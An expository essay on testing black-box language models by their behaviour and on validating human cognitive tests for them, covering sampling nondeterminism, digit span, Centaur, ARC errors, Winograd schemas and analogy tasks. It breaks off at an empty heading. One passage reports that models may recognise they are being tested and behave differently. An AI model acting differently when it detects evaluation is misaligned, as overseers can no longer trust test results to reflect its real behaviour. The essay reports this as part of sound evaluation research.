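# Testing black-box AI models by their behaviour, and validating human cognitive tests before they are used on them

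## Black-box models, behavioural evaluation and cognitive tests

In behavioural evaluation, a researcher gives an AI model chosen inputs and draws conclusions from the pattern of its outputs, without relying on the model's internals. Most of the models researchers now study this way are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because these models accept ordinary language, researchers can give them almost any test that a psychologist could give a person in writing. Many have given them cognitive tests, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring a mental ability such as memory or reasoning.

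Psychologists built cognitive tests for people and checked them on people. A language model can produce a score on one within minutes, but what the score means is much less clear. In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2024) asks whether a model that passes a human test for some ability has that ability. Answering this requires knowing roughly how a model produces an answer and how a human test comes to measure anything.

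### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to such models, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, $f$ is the function the network computes, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, which still includes the user's prompt. It repeats this to build the answer one token at a time. So-called reasoning models use the same process to produce a long stretch of working before the answer.

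The software can pick the next token in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling makes a weighted random draw, so that a token with a probability of 30% comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. The network gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

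$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become roughly 84% and 16% at 0.5, and 60% and 40% at 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%, which is why people use "temperature zero" to mean greedy decoding.

Sampling is the obvious reason the same question can get different answers on different days. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which covers two older models, almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 gave a new text. But even at temperature zero, about 24% of runs gave a distinct output for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for the small Llama 3.1 model.

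Rounding causes this leftover variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. A graphics chip splits its sums into parallel pieces, and the order in which it combines them can depend on what else it is processing. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests the chip handles together varies with the load on the server. The rounding error is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then differs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues,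 2026) measured token probabilities in four models and found that, in all of them, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied clearly, while those near 0 or 1 varied very little.

How much hardware and batch size affect a model's score depends on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For a small model without long reasoning, it was under 2 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point, and 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Many psychological tests are short, so their scores fall at the more variable end of this range.

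A model can produce different text on each run and still get a similar score. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same software task, with a success rate close to 96% each time. GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, a restriction that is now fairly common. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests with a non-default temperature return an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. A researcher who works with such a model has to accept the developer's setting and repeat the test. Yuan and colleagues also recommend repetition where the budget allows it, with many sampled runs reported as mean accuracy with error bars. A model's score is then an estimate of its average over possible runs, of which any single run is one sample.

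### Two senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box for two reasons, which they often conflate. One is that the developers of the strongest models keep the weights secret and sell access that lets customers send and receive text. Ivanova points out that outside researchers therefore can't search the training data for the test's items, rule out that the developer trained the model on the task being tested, or be sure that the same model will be available next year to repeat the study. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, and ordinary requests to them now fail, although researchers can apply for continued access. Developers may also withhold some of a model's output. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered users summaries of the model's reasoning but not the raw text.

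The other reason is that researchers do not fully understand how the models work. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen include models whose weights anyone can download. A researcher can run them on a private machine, record every number the network computes, and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanisms behind language models' cognitive abilities "poorly understood", and all six models in its experiments had public weights. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy about them but does not explain the model's answers. It may not reveal the training data either, which developers often withhold.

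A "black-box model" here is one whose inner workings are either closed to the researcher or open but too poorly understood to explain what the model does. The level of access also varies. De Langis and colleagues wanted the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, as well as the answer it produced, and they left out GPT-4o because their method needed numbers from specific points in its responses. Using such probabilities still counts as studying outputs, because they are the last thing the network computes before the software picks a token. Behavioural evaluation is possible with every kind of access, and research programmes such as "machine behaviour" and "machine psychology" have developed around it.

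### How psychologists build a test for people

Digit span is a simple and widely used memory test. An examiner reads out a list of digits, typically one per second, and the person repeats it. The lists get longer until the person fails, and the longest list they can repeat is their span. In a backward version, the person repeats the digits in reverse order.

A test like this starts from a construct, which is an ability or trait that the designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. In forward digit span, the construct is short-term memory capacity, or how much a person can hold in mind for a few seconds. The designers then write items, the individual questions or tasks in the test. Each list of digits in digit span is an item.

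Next the designers try the items on a sample of people. For each item, they measure how many people pass it and how closely passing it correlates with doing well on the rest of the test. They drop items like a list of three digits, which every adult can repeat and so can't be used to distinguish between adults. They also drop lists like 1-9-4-5-1-9-8-4. Anyone who spots the two familiar years would have only two things to remember instead of eight, so passing would depend partly on noticing the years and would correlate less with doing well on the other lists.

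People who do well on one of the remaining items tend to do well on the others. Statisticians explain this correlation with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model. They infer it from the pattern in the data, so calling it "short-term memory" is an interpretation that needs separate evidence.

The designers also fix the instructions, including how fast to read, whether to repeat a list, and when to stop. An examiner who reads the digits in groups of three makes the task easier, so the scores would no longer be comparable. The designers then give the finished test to a large sample of the people it is meant for, called the norm group. Examiners use the resulting norms to see where a raw score falls among other people's scores. De Langis and colleagues used a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for backward digit span. A span of 7 is then a little over one standard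 deviation above the mean, and they estimated that about 14% of people reach it. Those norms came from a study of elderly people, so the 14% describes the elderly better than it describes adults in general. The researchers would have preferred the norms of the Wechsler scales, the standard commercial intelligence tests, but these are proprietary.

A test's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the scores are across repetitions, rewordings and different items for the same construct. Validity is how well the evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. Psychologists disagree about what validity requires, but on this definition it applies to an interpretation, not to the test alone. For example, a digit span score may be good evidence about someone's short-term memory but no evidence about their honesty.

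### A digit span of more than fifty

Adults repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards on average. De Langis and colleagues gave both tasks to six language models from 2024, using random lists of up to 50 digits and 30 variants of the prompt. The models repeated digits forwards with 98% to 100% accuracy at every reported length, including 50. On the backward task, the smaller models began to fail at around 15 to 20 digits, and most models had a span between 11 and 20.

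One could report the forward result in any of these ways:

- The model repeated these lists correctly.
- The model can do the task of repeating a list of digits.
- The model has a short-term memory capacity of more than 50 digits.

The recorded answers are enough to show that the model repeated the lists. The claim that it can do the task also requires evidence that it would succeed on new lists, with other wordings and on other runs. Its success with random lists and varied prompts is good evidence that it would, at least up to 50 digits.

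The claim about memory capacity is doubtful because a language model can pass the test by copying. A person who takes the test hears each digit once, so whatever they repeat must come from memory. A language model has the whole list in its input while it produces every digit of the answer. A person with the list on a sheet of paper could also "repeat" fifty digits, but no psychologist would record that as a span of fifty. De Langis and colleagues accept that the comparison with people is "inherently flawed" for memory, though they still conclude that the models' memory is generally stronger than ours. Their backward result seems to measure a real limit, but the list is in the input there too, so the limit probably has more to do with reversing digits than with remembering them. Newer models may well reverse longer lists, but the same objection would apply.

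Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the sheet of paper. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and then asked whether it was some particular number $i$. They put each of the ten questions 200 times, in separate trials. If a model really settles on one number before the question comes, and answers honestly, then exactly one of the ten questions deserves a "yes", whichever number it is. The ten rates of "yes" must therefore add up to one:

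$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = 1$$

Seven of the models answered "no" to everything, so their sums were zero. Llama 3.1 70B, which repeated 50 digits almost perfectly in de Langis and colleagues' test, scored 0.465. A few models scored close to one, but this is weak evidence that they had settled on a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

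Some models that copy long lists without error do badly at the guessing game, where the thing to remember is missing from the text. This is a reason to doubt that a forward span of 50 reflects the capacity that digit span measures in people. The guessing game is not a replacement for digit span, though, because the model has to commit to a choice of its own rather than retain something the examiner supplied.

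In a harder task, Huang and colleagues asked models to pick four numbers silently and keep track of them through a series of shuffles and removals. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 4 of 150 trials, and in 48 when it could write out its steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes long working before it answers, succeeded in all 150. Huang and colleagues regard the written working as a way around the missing memory. Where a model keeps the numbers matters a good deal for a claim about working memory in the human sense, because the human test depends on the person having nowhere to write. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the system can keep track of four numbers.

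## The argument for studying opaque models through their behaviour

The case for behavioural evaluation rests on three premises:

1. People who build, use or regulate an AI model need to know what it will do.
2. The model's internals are closed to them, or nobody can yet read its abilities from those internals.
3. Researchers can choose the model's inputs and observe what it does in response.

If all three hold, people need to study behaviour to get the knowledge they want. This is a weaker claim than saying that enough well-chosen tests would answer every question about a model, including how it arrives at its answers, or that behaviour is the only evidence there is. Similarly, a doctor needs to ask patients about their symptoms, but a scan may also help, and the two together may still not settle the diagnosis.

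### Machine behaviour and machine psychology

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues made an early and very broad version of the argument in *Machine behaviour* (2019). They wrote before ChatGPT, and most of their examples are algorithms that rank news, trade shares, score credit or drive cars. These algorithms affect people's lives in ways that are hard to predict. Many are also black boxes in both senses, because companies keep them secret and even their makers find them hard to interpret.

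Rahwan and colleagues wanted scientists to study machines somewhat as biologists study animals. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the science of animal behaviour, had distinguished four kinds of question about anything an animal does, and they adapted his questions to machines. For a social media feed that mostly shows people opinions they already hold, the questions might be:

- Mechanism: what leads the algorithm to rank one post above another?
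- Development: how did it come to do this, through its engineers' choices, its training data or its later experience with users?
- Function: what keeps the behaviour going? A site that holds people's attention may do better commercially than one that doesn't.
- Evolution: what did the algorithm inherit from earlier ones, whose parts developers copied and reused?

Answering the question about mechanism may require looking inside the machine. Rahwan and colleagues call for more work on this, so their programme is wider than behavioural evaluation. They also warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, since a machine's intelligence may be of a quite different kind. This warning matters for anyone who uses a human test on a machine.

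In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) make the narrower proposal of studying language models through the relation between their inputs and outputs, using experiments inspired by psychology. They prefer behaviour to internals because behaviour is what users meet, and because it is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about a model's weights. They add that many interesting behaviours appear only in very large models, and that a behavioural experiment is about as easy to run on a large model as on a small one. Academics can also run it on a closed model.

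Machine psychology differs from benchmarking, the usual way of testing AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use mainly to compare and improve models, so the score is what matters. Hagendorff and colleagues are more interested in patterns of behaviour and what these imply about the process behind them. They cite Dasgupta and others, who found that language models, like people, reason more accurately about believable situations than about unbelievable ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure for logical reasoning would hide.

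The argument "All cats are animals, and some animals are pets, so some cats are pets" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. "All cats are animals, and some animals are fish, so some cats are fish" has the same faulty form, but its conclusion is false. Someone who judges arguments by their logical form will reject both, while someone who judges them by whether the conclusion is true will reject only the second. A test made up only of arguments like the second would give both people full marks.

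Hagendorff and colleagues recommend this kind of design. The experimenter states in advance what a model would do if it had some ability and what it would do otherwise, and adds control conditions to rule out other explanations of success. Failures also need careful interpretation. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance, because people who can add still make slips in easy sums. A model may likewise have an ability but fail because of the way a researcher posed the task.

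Hagendorff and colleagues are more sceptical about asking a model to describe itself. They recommend treating its answers to personality or morality questionnaires as facts about the model under a particular prompt, not as fixed traits, because the answers depend heavily on the prompt.

### What interpretability can read

The argument assumes that nobody can read a model's abilities from its internals, and this is the premise most likely to become false. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does from its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. By October 2026 the field had enough established methods for a chapter in a graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

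One of these methods is activation patching. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Italy is", copy the activations at one point in the network from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that point carries information that the answer depends on. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will be easier to label than the raw activations.

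Researchers have used methods like these to identify some circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a particular computation. The textbook's standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dr Okonkwo" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely the next time "Dr" appears.

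This explains a real behaviour, and researchers can test the explanation by intervening in the network. But continuing a repeated pattern is much simpler than reasoning or working memory, and there is no established way to tell from a large model's weights how well it reasons. OpenAI can inspect every weight in its own models, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026). Pachocki also described AI as "grown, more than designed" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, 2026). Developers choose the training process but don't write in each resulting ability, so they have no design document that lists them.

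For now, interpretability supplements behavioural study rather than replacing it. The two also depend on each other. In activation patching, the researcher learns what a component does by seeing how the output changes, so someone must first have found a behaviour worth explaining and a way to measure it. Internals, in turn, might settle questions that outputs leave open. In Huang and colleagues' number-guessing game, for example, a model might answer "yes" at suitable rates whether or not it has chosen a number, but a researcher with access to the activations could look for the number there.

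If interpretability improved until researchers could predict a model's answers to new questions from its weights, they would have less need for behavioural study, but probably still some. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a mathematical description of a system can be correct and still be too long for anyone to use, and that an AI system's behaviour also depends on the people and other machines it interacts with. Researchers would also have to check their predictions against the model's actual behaviour.

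### Centaur and the two-step task

The main reason to doubt that behaviour is sufficient is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For example, aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying a jet engine does not explain how a bird flaps its wings.

A recent dispute over this concerns Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues built to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions by people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

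*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that good prediction does not support so strong a claim. It presents LAPITHS, a framework for judging claims that a model is human-like, and objects to the "ascription fallacy" of concluding that a system works like a human because it performs like one. Centaur is an obvious candidate for this mistake. Its developers trained it to match people's choices, so we should expect it to match them.

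The main example is the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. In each round, the participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly over the session.

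If a rocket goes to the planet it visits less often and the participant finds treasure there, someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick the same rocket again. Someone who plans ahead will switch to the other rocket, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. People show a mixture of the two strategies.

Da Pelo and colleagues measured how well a system predicts a person's choices by its average negative log-likelihood:

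$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(a_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the choice the person made at decision $t$, $x_t$ is the information the system had at that point, and $N$ is the number of decisions. A lower score is better. A system that gave every choice a probability of 50% would score $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

They then gave several general-purpose models that had not been trained on Psych-101 a document describing the task's rewards. The table compares some of these models' results with the published figures for Centaur and two other predictors. Its last column gives the constant probability that would produce each score.

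| Predictor | Average NLL | Equivalent probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with the document | 0.55 | 58% |
| Standard psychological model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with current outcomes removed | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 with current outcomes removed | 0.69 | 50% |

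The general-purpose models came close to Centaur, and the gap for Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant by an approximate test. This is a weak challenge to Centaur's predictive ability because the document listed where each rocket would go in a given round and which aliens would give treasure, while the people in the experiment had to guess both. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's outcomes, the models did hardly better than a coin toss.

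The scores are also calculated differently. Centaur's score comes directly from its token probabilities, while Da Pelo and colleagues counted how often each model matched the person's choice across 150 repeated answers at temperature zero. At that setting, answers differ only because of small effects such as rounding error, so the counts may not accurately reflect the model's probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues advise against a strict comparison.

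The experiment illustrates the general point about mechanisms well. A system with something like an answer sheet predicted people's choices almost as well as a system trained on millions of human decisions, though it clearly did not learn from treasure and junk as people do. The average score did not reveal this, but removing the outcomes, which was also a behavioural experiment, did. The comparison is therefore evidence against inferring a mechanism from a single measure of fit. It is much less of a problem for someone who varies the inputs to find out what a system relies on.

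Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's design with what psychologists believe people do in this task. They listed four features: learning step by step from feedback, planning with knowledge of the routes, holding information in mind between the choice and the reward, and being able to hold only a limited amount. They credited Centaur only with holding information in mind. Its weights do not change during the task, for instance, and it can look back over the whole session, whereas people can hold only about three or four items in working memory.

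A defender of Centaur could reply that it does take feedback into account, because its input for each choice includes every earlier result. Da Pelo and colleagues would say that this reproduces the effect of learning without the mechanism. This distinction matters a lot for a theory of human learning, but less for forecasting people's choices in similar experiments.

Evidence from inside a model can mislead in the same way. Centaur's developers reported that its internal activity predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. Da Pelo and colleagues showed general-purpose models an example pattern of brain activity, then asked them to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the task. The models' answers had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real brain data, although the sizes of the numbers were often wrong. The models may largely have been repeating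 the example. These correlations are not comparable with Centaur's, but they suggest that a resemblance to brain data needs controls as much as a test score does.

Even people who care only about what a model will do can't ignore its mechanisms altogether. Two systems may give the same answer to every input researchers have tried and different answers to the next one, for example because one relies on a shortcut or a memorised answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

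### Working back from wrong answers

Some patterns of behaviour can rule out many candidate mechanisms, even though behaviour may not identify the actual one. Wrong answers are especially useful for this. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so we can learn more about how someone reached an answer from a particular mistake than from a correct response.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and every other shape blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost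 shape red instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who gave this answer had probably found a pattern in the first two and not checked it against the third.

LeGris and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and asked it to propose small edits that would make the program produce the wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the person's or model's answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. Each program they kept is a precise hypothesis about the rule the person or model followed.

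The method found matching programs for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people, after trivial mistakes such as misclicks and copied grids were excluded. It also found them for between 51% and 63% of the errors made by two reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort.

When people and models made mistakes, both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one. On puzzles with a human-written program, the programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but not lengthen it. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5%. GPT-OSS-120B's errors became simpler as its reasoning effort fell. At high effort, the programs for its errors were 19% shorter than those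 for correct answers, and at low effort they were 29% shorter. The most common mistake for both people and models was to apply the correct operation using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape.

Models and people also tended to differ in which puzzles they found hard. Success rates correlated at 0.49 to 0.82 between models, but only 0.30 to 0.34 between models and people. Models' errors more often involved an added arithmetic step, while people more often left out a step of drawing or colouring. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers did moderately well on the less accurate model configurations, but were not reliably better than chance on the two that were more accurate than people. They worked only from rough counts of the operations in each program, so their failure on those two is weak evidence that the strongest models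 and people reason alike.

The method narrows down the rule behind an error but often does not identify it. About half of the errors had no matching program, and a typical human error with any match had two. The final grid also doesn't show how a person found the rule, whether by trying several or by seeing it at once. LeGris and colleagues say that learning about this process would take other evidence, such as response times or eye movements for people, and perhaps written reasoning for models. The most capable models now solve almost all of these puzzles, leaving few errors to study, so researchers will need harder tasks to apply the method to them.

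Da Pelo and colleagues count similar errors as one sign that a model might work like a person, and they accept that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and repetition in the two-step task. They still conclude that Centaur's mechanism is different from the human one. Matching errors are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching scores are, but they fall well short of proving it.

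### Whether to test closed models

The remaining premise is that researchers can observe a model's behaviour under inputs they control. With closed models this is only partly true, because the developer controls the model itself. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, ran into this problem when they adapted a psychological test of implicit bias for three OpenAI models. They reached the models through an Excel add-in that showed general names such as "GPT-4" but not the exact version. They had not kept the dates of the sessions, so they could not later establish which versions they had tested. Better records would have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the study on a version the company no longer offered.

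A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if it then behaves differently, the results are a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of such recognition in this model than in GPT-6 Astra.

Ivanova considers whether researchers should stop giving closed models cognitive tests altogether, because outsiders can check so little about them. A result that nobody can repeat, from a model whose training nobody can inspect, is weak scientific evidence.

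She replies that researchers will go on testing these models anyway, and have good practical reasons to do so. Closed models are often the most capable, so studying them shows what AI can do. People also need to know which tasks they can trust these models with and what safety risks they pose. She suggests that basic research on the cognitive abilities of AI should prioritise open models, while applied studies of performance and safety can use both, with a warning that results from closed models may not replicate or generalise.

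This division seems sensible, but open models don't fully solve the problem. Their developers often withhold the training data too, and findings from an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one. Someone who wants to know whether a particular closed model is safe to use has to test that model, or rely on someone who has.

Developers can sometimes test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results (OpenAI, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, 2025). Such an exercise gives a second opinion on what a model does, but the testers still need to show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers in applied studies need to show this too when they draw conclusions beyond the tasks they tested. A hospital that tries a model on 500 patient records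 learns how the model did on those records. To conclude that the model reasons well about patients in general, the hospital also needs evidence that the test measures this kind of reasoning.

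## Why a correct answer can mislead about a model's abilities

In 1904, many people in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, read clocks, recognise playing cards and identify the composers of pieces of music. He gave every answer by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected the trainer of signalling to him. But Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and a board that examined him concluded that his abilities were real.

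The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. He had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and he also tried hiding the questioner's face. Hans failed in both cases. He had been watching people's faces for a slight change and stopping his tapping when he saw it. Pfungst could not keep this change off his own face even when he tried. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 talk.

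Hans could have reached his right answers by adding or by reading faces, so collecting more of them would not have shown which he was doing. Pfungst needed conditions in which a horse that could add would succeed and a horse that read faces would fail.

A language model can also get a right answer without the ability that the test's designers had in mind:

- Memorised items: the model's training data contained the question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination.
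- Word association: the right answer contains words that often occur near words in the question.
- Cues in the format: for example, the right option is usually the longest one, or always comes first.
- A different method: the model really works the answer out, but by a rule that the designers did not intend and that may fail on other items.

Contamination can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of a test's items and can solve a share $a$ of items it has never seen. Its expected score is then

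$$S = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the items and can solve half of the rest will score 65%. Someone who sees only the score can't work out either of the other two numbers. Testing the model on new items gives an estimate of the share it can solve without having memorised the answers, as long as the new items are about as hard as the old ones. Even then, the model may have seen very similar questions and adapted their answers, which Mitchell, borrowing a term from Subbarao Kambhampati, calls approximate retrieval.

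Researchers can also underestimate a model, when a test comes in a form it handles badly or demands a second skill that it lacks.

### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Researchers hoped that only a system with common sense would get both sentences right.

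According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), both sentences in a Winograd schema must read naturally, and readers must easily see who or what the pronoun refers to. Such pairs are hard to write, and the original challenge set has only 285 examples. Writers can also easily include a clue by accident. For example, a pair might use "The snake frightened the mouse because it was so venomous", with "timid" as the alternative word. "Venomous" appears with "snake" so often that a system could answer correctly without reading the first half of the sentence.

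*Back to Square One* (2021) looked for such clues using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with extra training on Winogrande, a large collection of similar sentences. The model chose the right noun in 89.7% of 272 sentences from the original challenge. When the researchers gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the score fell to 79.4% of 136 pairs. These percentages correspond to 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. The model therefore chose the same noun twice in every pair it failed, although the changed word should have made it switch.

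The researchers also tested models on sentences with much of the text missing. In one version they deleted the two nouns that the pronoun might refer to, and in another they kept only a fragment, such as "because it was so venomous". Guessing would get both sentences of a pair right 25% of the time.

| Test set | Whole sentence | Nouns deleted | Part of the sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
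| Original challenge without schemas that word association can solve | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Winogrande | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

Deleting the nouns leaves some real information, because a reader can guess that councilmen are more likely than demonstrators to refuse a permit, so the last column is the better test for shortcuts. In that column, the model beat chance on the original challenge, but not after the schemas with obvious associations were removed, so some sentences did allow shortcuts. But removing those schemas hardly changed the score for whole sentences, so simple association explains only a small part of that score. The rest could come from common sense, subtler patterns in Winogrande, or memory.

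RoBERTa is very weak by today's standards. A high score from a 2026 model on the original sentences would be even harder to interpret, because those sentences have been online for more than a decade.

### Letter-string analogies

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the psychologists concluded that it had developed the ability to reason by analogy without any training for the task.

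GPT-3 may have solved these puzzles because it had seen the alphabet in order many times, and perhaps some of the puzzles too. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) tested this by giving GPT-3 a shuffled alphabet, printed in the prompt, and making the changes skip a letter. On four of the six types of problem, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the ordinary problems. GPT-3 did better at removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, neither of which requires adding a letter that isn't already there.

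Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people and three models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, with similar scores on each. The models averaged between 35% and 49%, and did much worse on the altered alphabets than on the real one. Both people and models did badly on the hardest problems, where people averaged 26% and GPT-4 averaged 20%.

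They also altered a second test from the 2023 study, in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of digits. In the original version, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. They recruited 301 people for this test.

| Solver | Original grids | Missing entry moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
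| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

On the original grids, both models beat people. Moving the gap reversed the order, though it made the problems no harder for people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that wrote and ran code to look up the positions. It solved 70 of 120 problems, about the same rate as 196 people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse. A new shuffled alphabet gave almost the same results, so GPT-4 had probably not learned the answers from Hodel and West's published problems.

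The reply shows that a model can fail these problems for reasons other than an inability to reason by analogy, but it is less clear that difficulty with counting was the reason. The version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, while the version without code was prompted for only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could generally name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. Difficulty with counting does not obviously explain the grid results either, because GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine possible positions, yet its accuracy still fell by more than 30 points when the gap moved.

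Webb and colleagues invented the digit grids for their study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. The results fit a model that can solve some new problems but depends on a familiar layout or order much more than people do. Scoring lower than people also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy.

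These results all come from models released before reasoning models, so they can't be used to predict how a 2026 model would do with a shuffled alphabet.

### Theory of mind

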